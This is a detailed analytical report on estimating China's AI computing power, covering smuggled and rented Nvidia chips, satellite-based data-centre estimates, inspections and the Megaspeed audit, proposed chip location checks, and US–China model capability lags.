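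Epoch AI estimates that smuggled compute tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100 equivalents. The number of chips rose by about two-thirds, from 169,000 to 280,000, and faster chips account for the rest of the increase.

### How much of China's compute is smuggled

The estimates imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100e by the end of 2025 through legal imports and its own production. Adding the smuggled chips gives the total in the country:

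| Smuggled | Total in China | Smuggled share |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 H100e | 1.49 million | 19% |
| 660,000 H100e | 1.86 million | 35% |
| 1.6 million H100e | 2.8 million | 57% |

Smuggled chips could thus make up anything from a fifth to more than half of China's computing power. If the share is about a fifth, enforcement mostly works and investigators already know about most of the smuggling. If it is more than half, tighter limits on legal sales would affect less than half of China's supply.

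The uncertainty matters less for comparing countries, since even 2.8 million H100e would be only 14 per cent of the world total.

CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up about 10 per cent of the training compute that China acquired in 2024 (with a range of 1 to 40 per cent), but only 6 per cent of the inference compute (with a range of 1 to 30 per cent). The inference share was probably lower because China could then legally import the H20, which is well suited to inference.

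### Which estimates confirm one another

Several other estimates are close to Epoch AI's, but some of them share its assumptions. CNAS estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Its simulation, by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, covers small traders who use shell companies as well as cloud companies that act as fronts for large purchases.

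ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025. It estimated a total of 452,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million. It counted each of CNAS's chips as one H100e, although CNAS assumed that about a third of them were older A100s, which have less than a third of the H100's rated speed. Epoch AI converts CNAS's chips to 103,000 H100e, and using that figure would lower ChinaTalk's total by nearly 40,000.

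Epoch AI took its figures for the number of sellers in 2024 and the number of chips per seller from CNAS. If CNAS set these too high, the estimates by CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI will probably all be too high. Fist, Grunewald and ChinaTalk's analyst Aqib Zakaria commented on Epoch AI's work before publication. Their comments may have improved it, but they make the three estimates less independent.

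Epoch AI's diversion model does not use CNAS's figures for sellers, but it relies on the Super Micro case, which also influenced ChinaTalk's result. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose by 30 per cent after news of the case, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. An estimate that already allows for undiscovered schemes should not rise that much when one of them is discovered.

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites "one estimate" that over 450,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. This is almost certainly not a new measurement, and could be ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100e or Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 chips.

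C4ADS (2026) has stronger evidence but a far smaller total. It found Chinese government records of universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million in about six months. It also found 50 diverted shipments, worth about $13.4 million, in trade data for 2023 to 2025. At the price the universities and institutes paid, about $30,000 a chip, the shipments would hold around 440 chips. Together, that is about 500 chips, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate. These records are good evidence that restricted chips reach Chinese institutions, and they sometimes identify the buyer, but they cannot confirm or refute a total of several hundred thousand.

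SemiAnalysis instead compares the number of chips that factories ship with the number that data centres outside China appear to have installed, and finds that many are missing. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips requiring more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips, assuming one kilowatt each. At 1.25 kilowatts each, as in the Super Micro calculation, it would be 1.2 million. Depending on how many are B200s, that is between one and two million H100e.

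This looks much higher than Epoch AI's 660,000, but it also includes most of 2026. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade in public statistics for 2026. Servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers. At $400,000 per server and eight chips in each, $11 billion would buy about 220,000 chips. Some of these may be legal, since Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under new American licences. If the other 180,000 were B200s, they would add 450,000 H100e and bring Epoch AI's total to about 1.1 million, so both estimates could be right.

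According to Nanos and colleagues, prices did not jump until 2026, so the gap that Juniewicz found in Malaysia's trade records for 2024 and 2025 probably includes more ordinary servers.

SemiAnalysis's estimate is the most independent check on the others, but outsiders cannot examine it properly because the firm sells its chip-tracking model to subscribers and relies partly on private sources. The firm also has to know about nearly every data centre outside China, because chips in any it missed would appear to have been smuggled.

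| Estimate | Period | Smuggled chips | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | Press reports and a model of smuggling routes |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100e | CNAS's figure for 2024 and a similar model for 2025 |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100e | Known cases and CNAS's assumptions about sellers |
| C4ADS | 2023 to January 2026 | About 500 chips | Records that mention the chips explicitly |
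| Nanos and colleagues | To late 2026 | Over 1.5 gigawatts | Chips shipped minus known installations |

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Renting leaves no suspicious trade record. If a cloud company in Malaysia buys Nvidia servers and rents them to a Chinese developer, customs officers correctly record an import to Malaysia. The servers stay there, and the developer's engineers log in from China. If the data centre is in the United States, there may be no chip export to record. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* that the Commerce Department has allowed Chinese companies to use Nvidia hardware on American soil under both the Biden and Trump administrations.

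Such rentals have generally been legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, as Grunewald explains, though BIS issued a new rule on remote access in November 2026. Police therefore had little reason to investigate them, and few indictments exist from which to estimate a total. BIS began to map these rentals only recently, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

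ChinaTalk's estimate is 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The estimate starts with data centres abroad that Chinese companies have commissioned or are known to use. The largest source of uncertainty among them is a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ChinaTalk also includes projects by Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia, and data centres in the United States, Europe and elsewhere in Asia, for which it relies on tender documents and other reports. ChinaTalk then multiplies the total to allow for undiscovered rentals.

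That multiplier has the same weakness as Epoch AI's detection rate and is based on fewer cases. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute serves customers headquartered in China, and none would answer. ChinaTalk knows even less about smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips. A rule the Biden administration proposed in January 2024 would have required cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, giving officials much better data than any simulation.

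In ChinaTalk's full count, rented chips are the largest source of compute for Chinese companies:

| Source | H100e |
|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million |

Smuggled and rented chips together make up 52 per cent of this total. Grunewald puts the share at "almost half", but his estimate is weak support for this figure because he helped build the CNAS model behind ChinaTalk's figure for smuggling.

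A second estimate for ChinaTalk, by Nick Corvino, is a better test. Corvino worked out how much compute Chinese developers would need to train their models and serve their users, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The two analysts compared notes only after they had finished. Their agreement supports the total but not the division between sources, because the total would be the same if smuggling were 300,000 H100e higher and renting 300,000 lower.

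Adding rented and smuggled chips together may also count some of them twice. When a company like Megaspeed imports chips to Southeast Asia, one tracker may list them as available for rent, while another lists those that go missing as smuggled. Rented chips may also serve customers outside China, because a cloud company can rent the same machines to an American customer the following month.

Signal delays between China and foreign data centres probably do not prevent Chinese developers from using rented chips for large training runs. During training, the chips exchange data mainly with others in the same data centre, and engineers in China only need to send instructions and check progress. ChinaTalk doubts that such runs are feasible because of the delays, but a reader objected in a comment on the article and suggested that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are a more serious obstacle.

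China can lose access to rented compute much faster than to smuggled chips. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have suspended loans for related projects. ChinaTalk made its estimate before this happened, so the amount that Chinese companies can rent may already be smaller.

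## Satellite images, inspections and chip location checks

Sales records and indictments describe chips on their way to a buyer. Once installed, 100,000 chips in one place draw as much electricity as a small city and turn nearly all of it into heat. The cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, so analysts can use satellite images of it to estimate the number of chips inside. A few thousand chips in a rented hall are much harder to spot. For those, officials depend on inspectors, and some American legislators want sellers to build in a way to check a chip's location remotely.

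### From a photograph to a chip count

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the institute compiles its database of large AI data centres. Analysts first have to find each site, and news reports often name only a county. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images for freshly cleared land, then recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data centre has rows of cooling units with fans, diesel generators for power cuts and an electrical substation (often roofed in China).

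The cooling units matter most. From the specifications of hundreds of products, Epoch AI worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its floor area and the number and width of its fans. That gives the site's IT power, the electricity available to servers and network equipment:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The next step converts power into chips:

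number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)

The factor of 1.74, which Epoch AI takes from an Nvidia server, accounts for the power used by everything in the racks besides the AI chips. Suppose a site has 100 megawatts of IT power and its chips draw 1,200 watts each. It can power about 48,000 chips, and if each has 2.5 times the H100's rated speed, the site holds about 120,000 H100e. If the owner had filled it with H100s, which draw 700 watts, it would hold about 82,000 H100e. The roof looks the same in a photograph either way, so Epoch AI usually has to infer the chip type from its data on which chips the owner had bought by the previous quarter.

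A cooling unit's true capacity can in theory be twice or half what the model predicts, but Epoch AI's estimates have fallen between 77 and 118 per cent of reference values. It expects to be within a factor of 1.4 four times out of five. The 77 to 118 per cent range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using some of the same reference data. Its worst published mistake was at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, where analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The model cannot handle Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans.

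Other documents help to catch such errors. American operators need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often lists each generator's capacity and includes blueprints. A permit for a Google building in Omaha listed a cooling capacity almost identical to Epoch AI's estimate of 210.5 megawatts. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of the power per building, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. But permits describe plans, which change, and in many countries nobody publishes them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on permits and company statements. The study does little to check Epoch AI's estimates, however, because its author worked on the same database.

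### Huawei's site at Horinger

Satellite images matter most for China, because there is so little other evidence. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied the method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the northern zone because it has few cooling towers and so probably holds ordinary servers. The four remaining buildings have enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power.

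They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured ghost images because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different instant and the blades move in between. By August 2026 three buildings were in operation. Cottier and Bye expect the fourth to start up in December, because a local government notice reported its completion in September and servers take a few months to install.

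The images cannot show how full the racks are. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the database entry for the site, assumes 76 per cent occupancy, the reported rate for the whole Horinger development zone, not just Huawei's part. This lowers the power estimate for the four buildings to about 217 megawatts, including 170 for the three in operation. To estimate the number of chips, Cottier and Bye used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed four months between sale and installation. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. At 0.76 H100e each, the 910Cs alone come to 80,000 H100e. The published total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

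Much of that range comes from things satellite images can't show, such as how full the racks are. The central estimate would be about 107,000 H100e with full racks and about 53,000 with half-full racks. The estimated chip mix also depends on sales estimates, on which analysts disagree. Cottier and Bye point out that Horinger would have taken about 11 per cent of the 910Cs sold by March 2026, which is plausible. But this is a weak test, since almost any smaller number would also have passed.

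The main result compares Horinger with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put that site at 1,112,000 H100e in August 2026. By late November, Epoch AI had raised the figure to 1,475,000.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2, August | Colossus 2, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW | 1,246 MW |
| Compute | 81,000 H100e | 1,112,000 H100e | 1,475,000 H100e |
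| Compute per megawatt | about 480 H100e | about 1,180 H100e | about 1,180 H100e |
| Horinger's compute as a share | | 7% | 5.5% |

Horinger has 18 per cent of the power that Colossus 2 had in August but only 7 per cent of the compute, because Huawei's chips do much less computation per watt. Comparing Chinese and American data centres in megawatts therefore overstates China's relative compute.

Cottier and Bye also state that Horinger has less than a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 2. Their range for Horinger was 3 to 13 per cent of Colossus 2's August capacity, so this was likely but not certain. Colossus 2 has since expanded, which brings the top of the range just under 10 per cent. Horinger's capacity is also harder to check, because it has no investor filing like the one for Colossus 2. In that filing, SpaceX disclosed that its first cluster at Colossus 2 had about 110,000 processors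 and 210 megawatts of computing power, close to the 200 megawatts for which Epoch AI had counted enough chillers.

Comparing the largest sites is also a poor guide to national totals, since a country can spread its chips over many smaller ones. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data centre regions and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, mapped more than 1,000 Chinese facilities with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts, or 43 per cent of the American total of 56. They note that earlier published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. Their totals include ordinary data centres, like the northern zone at Horinger, so they measure buildings and electricity rather than AI chips.

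### Counting announced supercomputers

Before it used satellite images, Epoch AI helped build a catalogue of AI supercomputers from public announcements. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025. The catalogue includes only systems on a single campus with at least 1 per cent of the performance of the leading system at the time. The United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance and China 15 per cent.

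The catalogue covers only 10 to 20 per cent of what existed, and its coverage is uneven. It includes 43 per cent of the H100s that Meta reported owning, but about 3 per cent of ByteDance's comparable chips and none of Tencent's. It includes hardly any of the chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Pilz and colleagues knew of about 30,000 H20s that DeepSeek probably owned, but left them out because they could not tell whether the chips were all in one place.

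Chinese owners have good reasons to keep quiet about their systems. When China announced new supercomputers in the late 2010s, American sanctions often followed, and in 2022 it stopped submitting machines to the Top500, the best-known international ranking. Owners of smuggled chips have even more reason to keep quiet. Chinese announcements may give the number of racks instead of chips, or one total for several sites. The catalogue's Chinese total is a lower bound because it cannot include unannounced systems. Epoch AI, which maintains the data, also removes the names of Chinese systems and rounds their figures. Pilz and colleagues withheld their method of finding these systems because some Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had since disappeared or turned into malware. The precaution is sensible, but it makes the Chinese data hard for others to check.

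China's true share could be higher or lower than 15 per cent, because the catalogue misses most American machines as well as most Chinese ones. If it captured 10 per cent of Chinese compute and 20 per cent of American compute, China would have 40 per cent as much as the United States, rather than the 20 per cent in the raw figures. If it captured 20 per cent of Chinese compute and 10 per cent of American compute, China would have 10 per cent as much.

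Growth trends drawn from the catalogue can also mislead. The combined performance of the Chinese systems in it was 3.5 times as high at the end of 2024 as a year earlier. The market research firm IDC, whose estimates Pilz and colleagues used to check their coverage, estimated that China's total grew by a factor of only 1.7. If IDC is right, finding a larger share of the machines roughly doubled the apparent growth factor.

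The newer satellite database has better coverage, which Epoch AI estimated in early December 2026 at 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. It still cannot give national shares directly, because Epoch AI includes smaller sites abroad than in the United States to cover a wider range of countries.

### Inspectors at the door

BIS inspectors can look inside a buyer's premises. They may visit before the agency decides on a licence, to check whether the business is real, or after delivery, to check whether the goods are where they should be. BIS has few officers abroad, and each covers several countries. They also need the host government's cooperation, and in China every visit goes through the Ministry of Commerce. If BIS cannot confirm that a buyer is genuine, it can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes it harder for American firms to sell to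 that company.

An inspection need not be large to uncover a large diversion. Suppose that 37 per cent of a buyer's servers are missing, and that an inspector picks ten serial numbers at random from the seller's shipping records and asks to see those machines. The chance that all ten are there is:

0.63¹⁰ ≈ 0.01

An inspector who checked ten servers would therefore detect the fraud 99 times in 100. If only 1 per cent were missing, the inspector would need to check about 300 servers for a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. These calculations fail if the buyer chooses which servers to show, or can move the same servers between sites ahead of the inspector.

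Sellers also inspect, and they know the chips' serial numbers. But sellers that find a problem may lose a customer. They may also not deal directly with the final buyer, because server makers and other firms resell their chips.

### The Megaspeed audit

Both weaknesses appear in the case of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company. Grunewald, citing Bloomberg, reports that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, worth at least $4.6 billion. In late 2025 Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request. It found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000, which is the 37 per cent used in the example above. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

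Nvidia later visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. It has not disclosed how many were in the warehouses. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

Nvidia's later statement may well be true, but it is not conclusive. Storage would explain why the data centres did not have the chips, but leaving them unused would be expensive for a rental company, since 50,000 chips cost about $1.7 billion at the average price Megaspeed paid. A count in 2026 also cannot show where a server was in 2025. An outside auditor could settle much of this by publishing the number of chips at each address and how it checked their serial numbers.

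The inspectors were also late. Commerce Department investigators began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, yet the imports continued until at least November 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), an interview with its China specialist Chris McGuire, helps explain why. Megaspeed was a Singaporean company on paper, so sellers needed no licence, and BIS received no application that would have led it to vet the buyer first. An official might have questioned how a company that ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash could place orders worth billions. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but the company kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers.

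Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in December 2026. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Huang admitted in an 11-hour interview with House members that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, but maintained that the company had not known. He could not recall key details about Megaspeed, according to a New York Times report in Slashdot's *The Most Glaring Contradiction in Jensen Huang's Testimony* (2026). Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee that he had probably become aware of possible smuggling around 2025. He also said that he had not known of any diversion by Megaspeed at the time, and that he could not answer for who his customers sold to.

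The senators repeatedly asked Huang how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire describes his answers as evasive. Huang had earlier said that Nvidia "counted every one". If it did, Nvidia would have the number, although it might have legal reasons for not giving it during an investigation. McGuire concludes that investigators should work out for themselves, with Nvidia and all of its customers, how many chips went to which data centres.

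### Measuring a chip's distance

A location check would replace occasional visits with a test that officials or sellers could repeat every day. Satellite navigation is of little use, since its signals barely reach the inside of a data centre and are easy to fake. Most proposals rely on signal delay instead. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and they have to go there and back:

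maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore gets a correct reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. It could be in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur, but not in China. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre. Even over a perfectly straight radio link, where signals travel about 50% faster, it would take about 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so a fast reply can prove that the chip is nearby. A slow reply does not prove that the chip is far away, because the network may have been busy.

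Near China, a location check has to confine the chip to a small circle. A 300-kilometre radius around Hanoi includes part of southern China, so a server in Hanoi would need a reply in well under 3 milliseconds, including the chip's processing time. The check is even harder in Hong Kong, which borders Shenzhen.

In December 2025 Nvidia described software that lets data centre operators monitor their chips, and Reuters reported that it could estimate a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. Installation is optional, so honest operators can use the software to prove where their chips are, but smugglers can decline to install it. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would, as introduced, give the Commerce Department 180 days to require a location check on controlled AI chips before export. Licence holders would have to tell BIS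 if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with.

Nvidia's main public objection is about security. David Reber, its chief security officer, argued in August 2025 that chips should have no backdoors or kill switches, because hackers would find them too. Supporters answer, correctly, that a location check needs only a signed reply and gives nobody the power to switch a chip off. But the bill also tells officials to study further mechanisms, so foreign buyers have reason to wonder what will come next. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20. If buyers elsewhere start to share that suspicion, some may turn to Huawei.

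Privacy seems the weaker concern. The check reveals a chip's distance from a known server, which is less specific than the street address a buyer normally gives the seller. An operator might reasonably object if Nvidia's software also collected other data. Cost is hard to judge before anyone has run such a system at scale. Recent Nvidia chips already contain a unique secret key, however, so much of the work would be writing software and running the servers that time the replies. The checks would be more burdensome for operators who keep their machines off outside networks for security.

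Reliability is a more serious problem. If 1 per cent of chips failed to reply in time on a given day, a company with 136,000 of them would produce 1,360 false alarms. Officials could tolerate that if a failed check led to a question or a visit rather than a penalty, and 50,000 chips failing to reply would still stand out. But a chip stored in a warehouse has no power, so it cannot reply. If Nvidia's account of Megaspeed is correct, the check would have flagged chips that were legally in storage, though it would at least have done so within days of their arrival, instead of leaving an auditor to find out in late 2025.

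Somebody who extracted a chip's secret key could also run the chip in China while a computer in Singapore answered its location checks. Each chip has its own key, so extracting thousands of them would be slow unless a smuggler found a flaw that all the chips shared. A check that begins in 2027 will not cover older chips whose owners never install the software.

### Who uses the chips

A chip in Malaysia would pass even a perfect location check if a Chinese developer were renting it remotely from Beijing. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) includes an opening statement in which the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complained that Chinese developers were renting chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba in the same way, so an inspector who found all 136,000 chips at the right addresses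 would still have to ask for the customer contracts.

Satellite images also can't show who is using a data center's chips, or for what. Epoch AI lists Anthropic and the software company Cursor among the users of Colossus 2, but it learned this from company announcements. Horinger probably serves a mixture of customers, and nobody outside China has published a list of them. The purpose is harder to establish than the user, because a chip gives off much the same heat whether it is training a weapons model or a shopping assistant, and a customer can switch between the two overnight without moving any servers.

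## Model releases and capability tests

Outsiders can see what a data centre has produced once a developer releases a model. Developers want customers, so they announce their models, publish test scores and let people try them. Trackers count the models each country releases and test them to estimate the capability lag between countries.

### Counting models by country

The most widely quoted count of notable models comes from a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand and Stanford HAI publishes by country. A model can qualify by advancing the state of the art, having historical significance or attracting many citations. The list for 2025 has 50 models from the United States, 30 from China and five from South Korea. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom have one each.

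Companies that release models frequently do well in this count, whether or not their models are the best. Alibaba had 11 notable models in 2025 and Anthropic had seven, although users rate Anthropic's best model higher than Alibaba's. LG alone made at least four of South Korea's five notable models.

As with papers, Stanford HAI uses full counting, so a model counts for every country where one of its authors works. Britain's total depends heavily on how models are assigned to countries. Google DeepMind is based in London, and in late 2025 Epoch AI listed its Gemini models under both the United States and the United Kingdom, but by May 2026 it listed them only under the United States. Stanford HAI credits Google with 12 notable models in 2025 and Britain with one.

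Counting by training compute leaves less to the compiler's judgement. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and a common rule of thumb gives the total for a training run:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Huawei trained its Pangu Ultra model, which has 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). That comes to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute.

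By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Four were Chinese, two were French, one was Saudi, and the rest were American if Google DeepMind counts as American. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* uses a threshold a hundred times lower, 10²³ FLOP, an amount of training compute that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. China accounts for 12 per cent of the models above the higher threshold, but about a quarter of all large-scale models in Epoch AI's data. The two shares are from different dates, but the lower threshold also includes many models that are far from the frontier.

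Many developers do not disclose enough to apply the formula, so Epoch AI uses a model's test results to infer how much compute it probably took. When analysts tried this on models whose compute they knew, they were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. They estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which is above the threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, which is below it. Another 22 models might belong on the list.

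Even exact figures for training compute would understate the capabilities of efficient models, so comparing models' capabilities requires testing them. DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4 two years earlier, but R1 is clearly the stronger model.

### Joining many tests into one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. No single benchmark can track progress for long, because the best models eventually get nearly everything right and their scores no longer show which is better. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines many benchmarks into one score per model.

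The commentator scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, gives a plain account of how this works. The method comes from exam research, where it is called item response theory. Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D*, which is the capability needed to score 50 per cent, and a slope *a*, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability:

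predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 142 should score 17 per cent, one at 150 should score 50 per cent, and one at 158 should score 83 per cent. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the published scores at once. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, provided that enough other models link those tests.

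The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to those two. Scores also change as new results come in. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in Epoch AI's May 2026 data and 161.7 in its September data.

### From scores to months

To find the US–China lag on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score so far and looks for the last date on which the best American score was no more than one point higher. The time since then is the lag. These are the models that led the index in turn, with the September 2026 scores from Epoch AI:

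| Leading model | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 |

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It scores 157.3, which is above GPT-5.3 Codex and more than a point below GPT-5.4 Pro. The American frontier was therefore last at K3's level just before 5 March, so K3 was 4.4 months behind on its release day. The 90 per cent range for K3's score is 154.7 to 159.7, which gives a lag of 5.3 months at the low end and 2.8 months at the high end.

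Between January 2023 and December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14, peaking in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The average covers every day, including the long waits between Chinese releases, when the lag grows by a day each day. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro, both from August 2026, scored below K3. If no other Chinese model had passed K3 by 5 December, the lag that day would have been nine months, simply because time had passed.

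The same method works for other countries. The best French model in the data, Mistral Medium 3.5, scored 142.5 in April 2026, about 13 months behind.

All these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. An official deciding whether to restrict a new capability would rather know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, which can be much longer. The first Chinese model to pass OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, was Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. That took over nine months, when the backward-looking lag was under six months. Extending the trend lines, scaling01 expects Chinese models to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch. This forecast depends on both countries keeping to their recent pace.

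### How eight points can mean four months

From January to late May 2026, open-weight models were on average eight points and four months behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is roughly a comparison of China with the United States. But the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate eight points should take longer:

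8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

Most of the discrepancy comes from the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the test scores. It treats an open-weight model as level with an older leader if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If the open-weight model needed the higher central score instead, the average lag would be six months.

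The estimated lag between open-weight models and the frontier depends on how close two scores must be to count as level. On 28 May, the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6, which was 7.8 points behind the leader, GPT-5.5 Pro, at 159.4. Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to pass 151.6, on 18 November, so the strict lag was 6.3 months. If K2.6's score is close enough to count as level with GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2), the lag starts on 5 February, when GPT-5.3 Codex took the lead, and falls to 3.7 months, even though the gap in points is the same.

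The rest of the discrepancy is small and probably reflects the frontier's uneven pace. The frontier rose at about 21 points a year between October 2025 and April 2026, and when it rises faster, each month corresponds to more points.

When the leading score barely rises, a small difference in score becomes a large difference in months. The leading score rose by only 0.3 points between August and mid-November 2025. Two Chinese models released four days apart in April 2026 scored on either side of that flat stretch. In the September data, DeepSeek V4 Pro is at 149.2 and Kimi K2.6 is at 151.0. Counting strictly, V4 Pro was 8.5 months behind on its release day and K2.6 was five months behind, though their ranges overlap.

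### What the American government found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department. The White House's AI plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models. On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5.

CAISI also uses item response theory, but applies it to individual tasks and gives equal weight to five fields, from mathematics to cybersecurity. Its estimate of eight months is close to the 8.5 months that the ECI gives for the same model under the strict rule. Epoch AI's estimate of four months is lower largely because it averaged over the best open-weight models and used a lenient rule for ties, while CAISI tested a single model that was probably not China's best.

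DeepSeek's own report made V4 Pro look much stronger, about level with American models released two months earlier. The choice of tests explains the difference. These are some of CAISI's results for V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
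| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 46% |
| Translating programs into other languages (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

Someone who saw only the top three rows would conclude that V4 Pro had almost caught up. CAISI chose its tests before it had the results, so it could not have excluded tests because DeepSeek did well on them. But it did decide which kinds of task to include, and an evaluator with other priorities could reasonably estimate a different lag.

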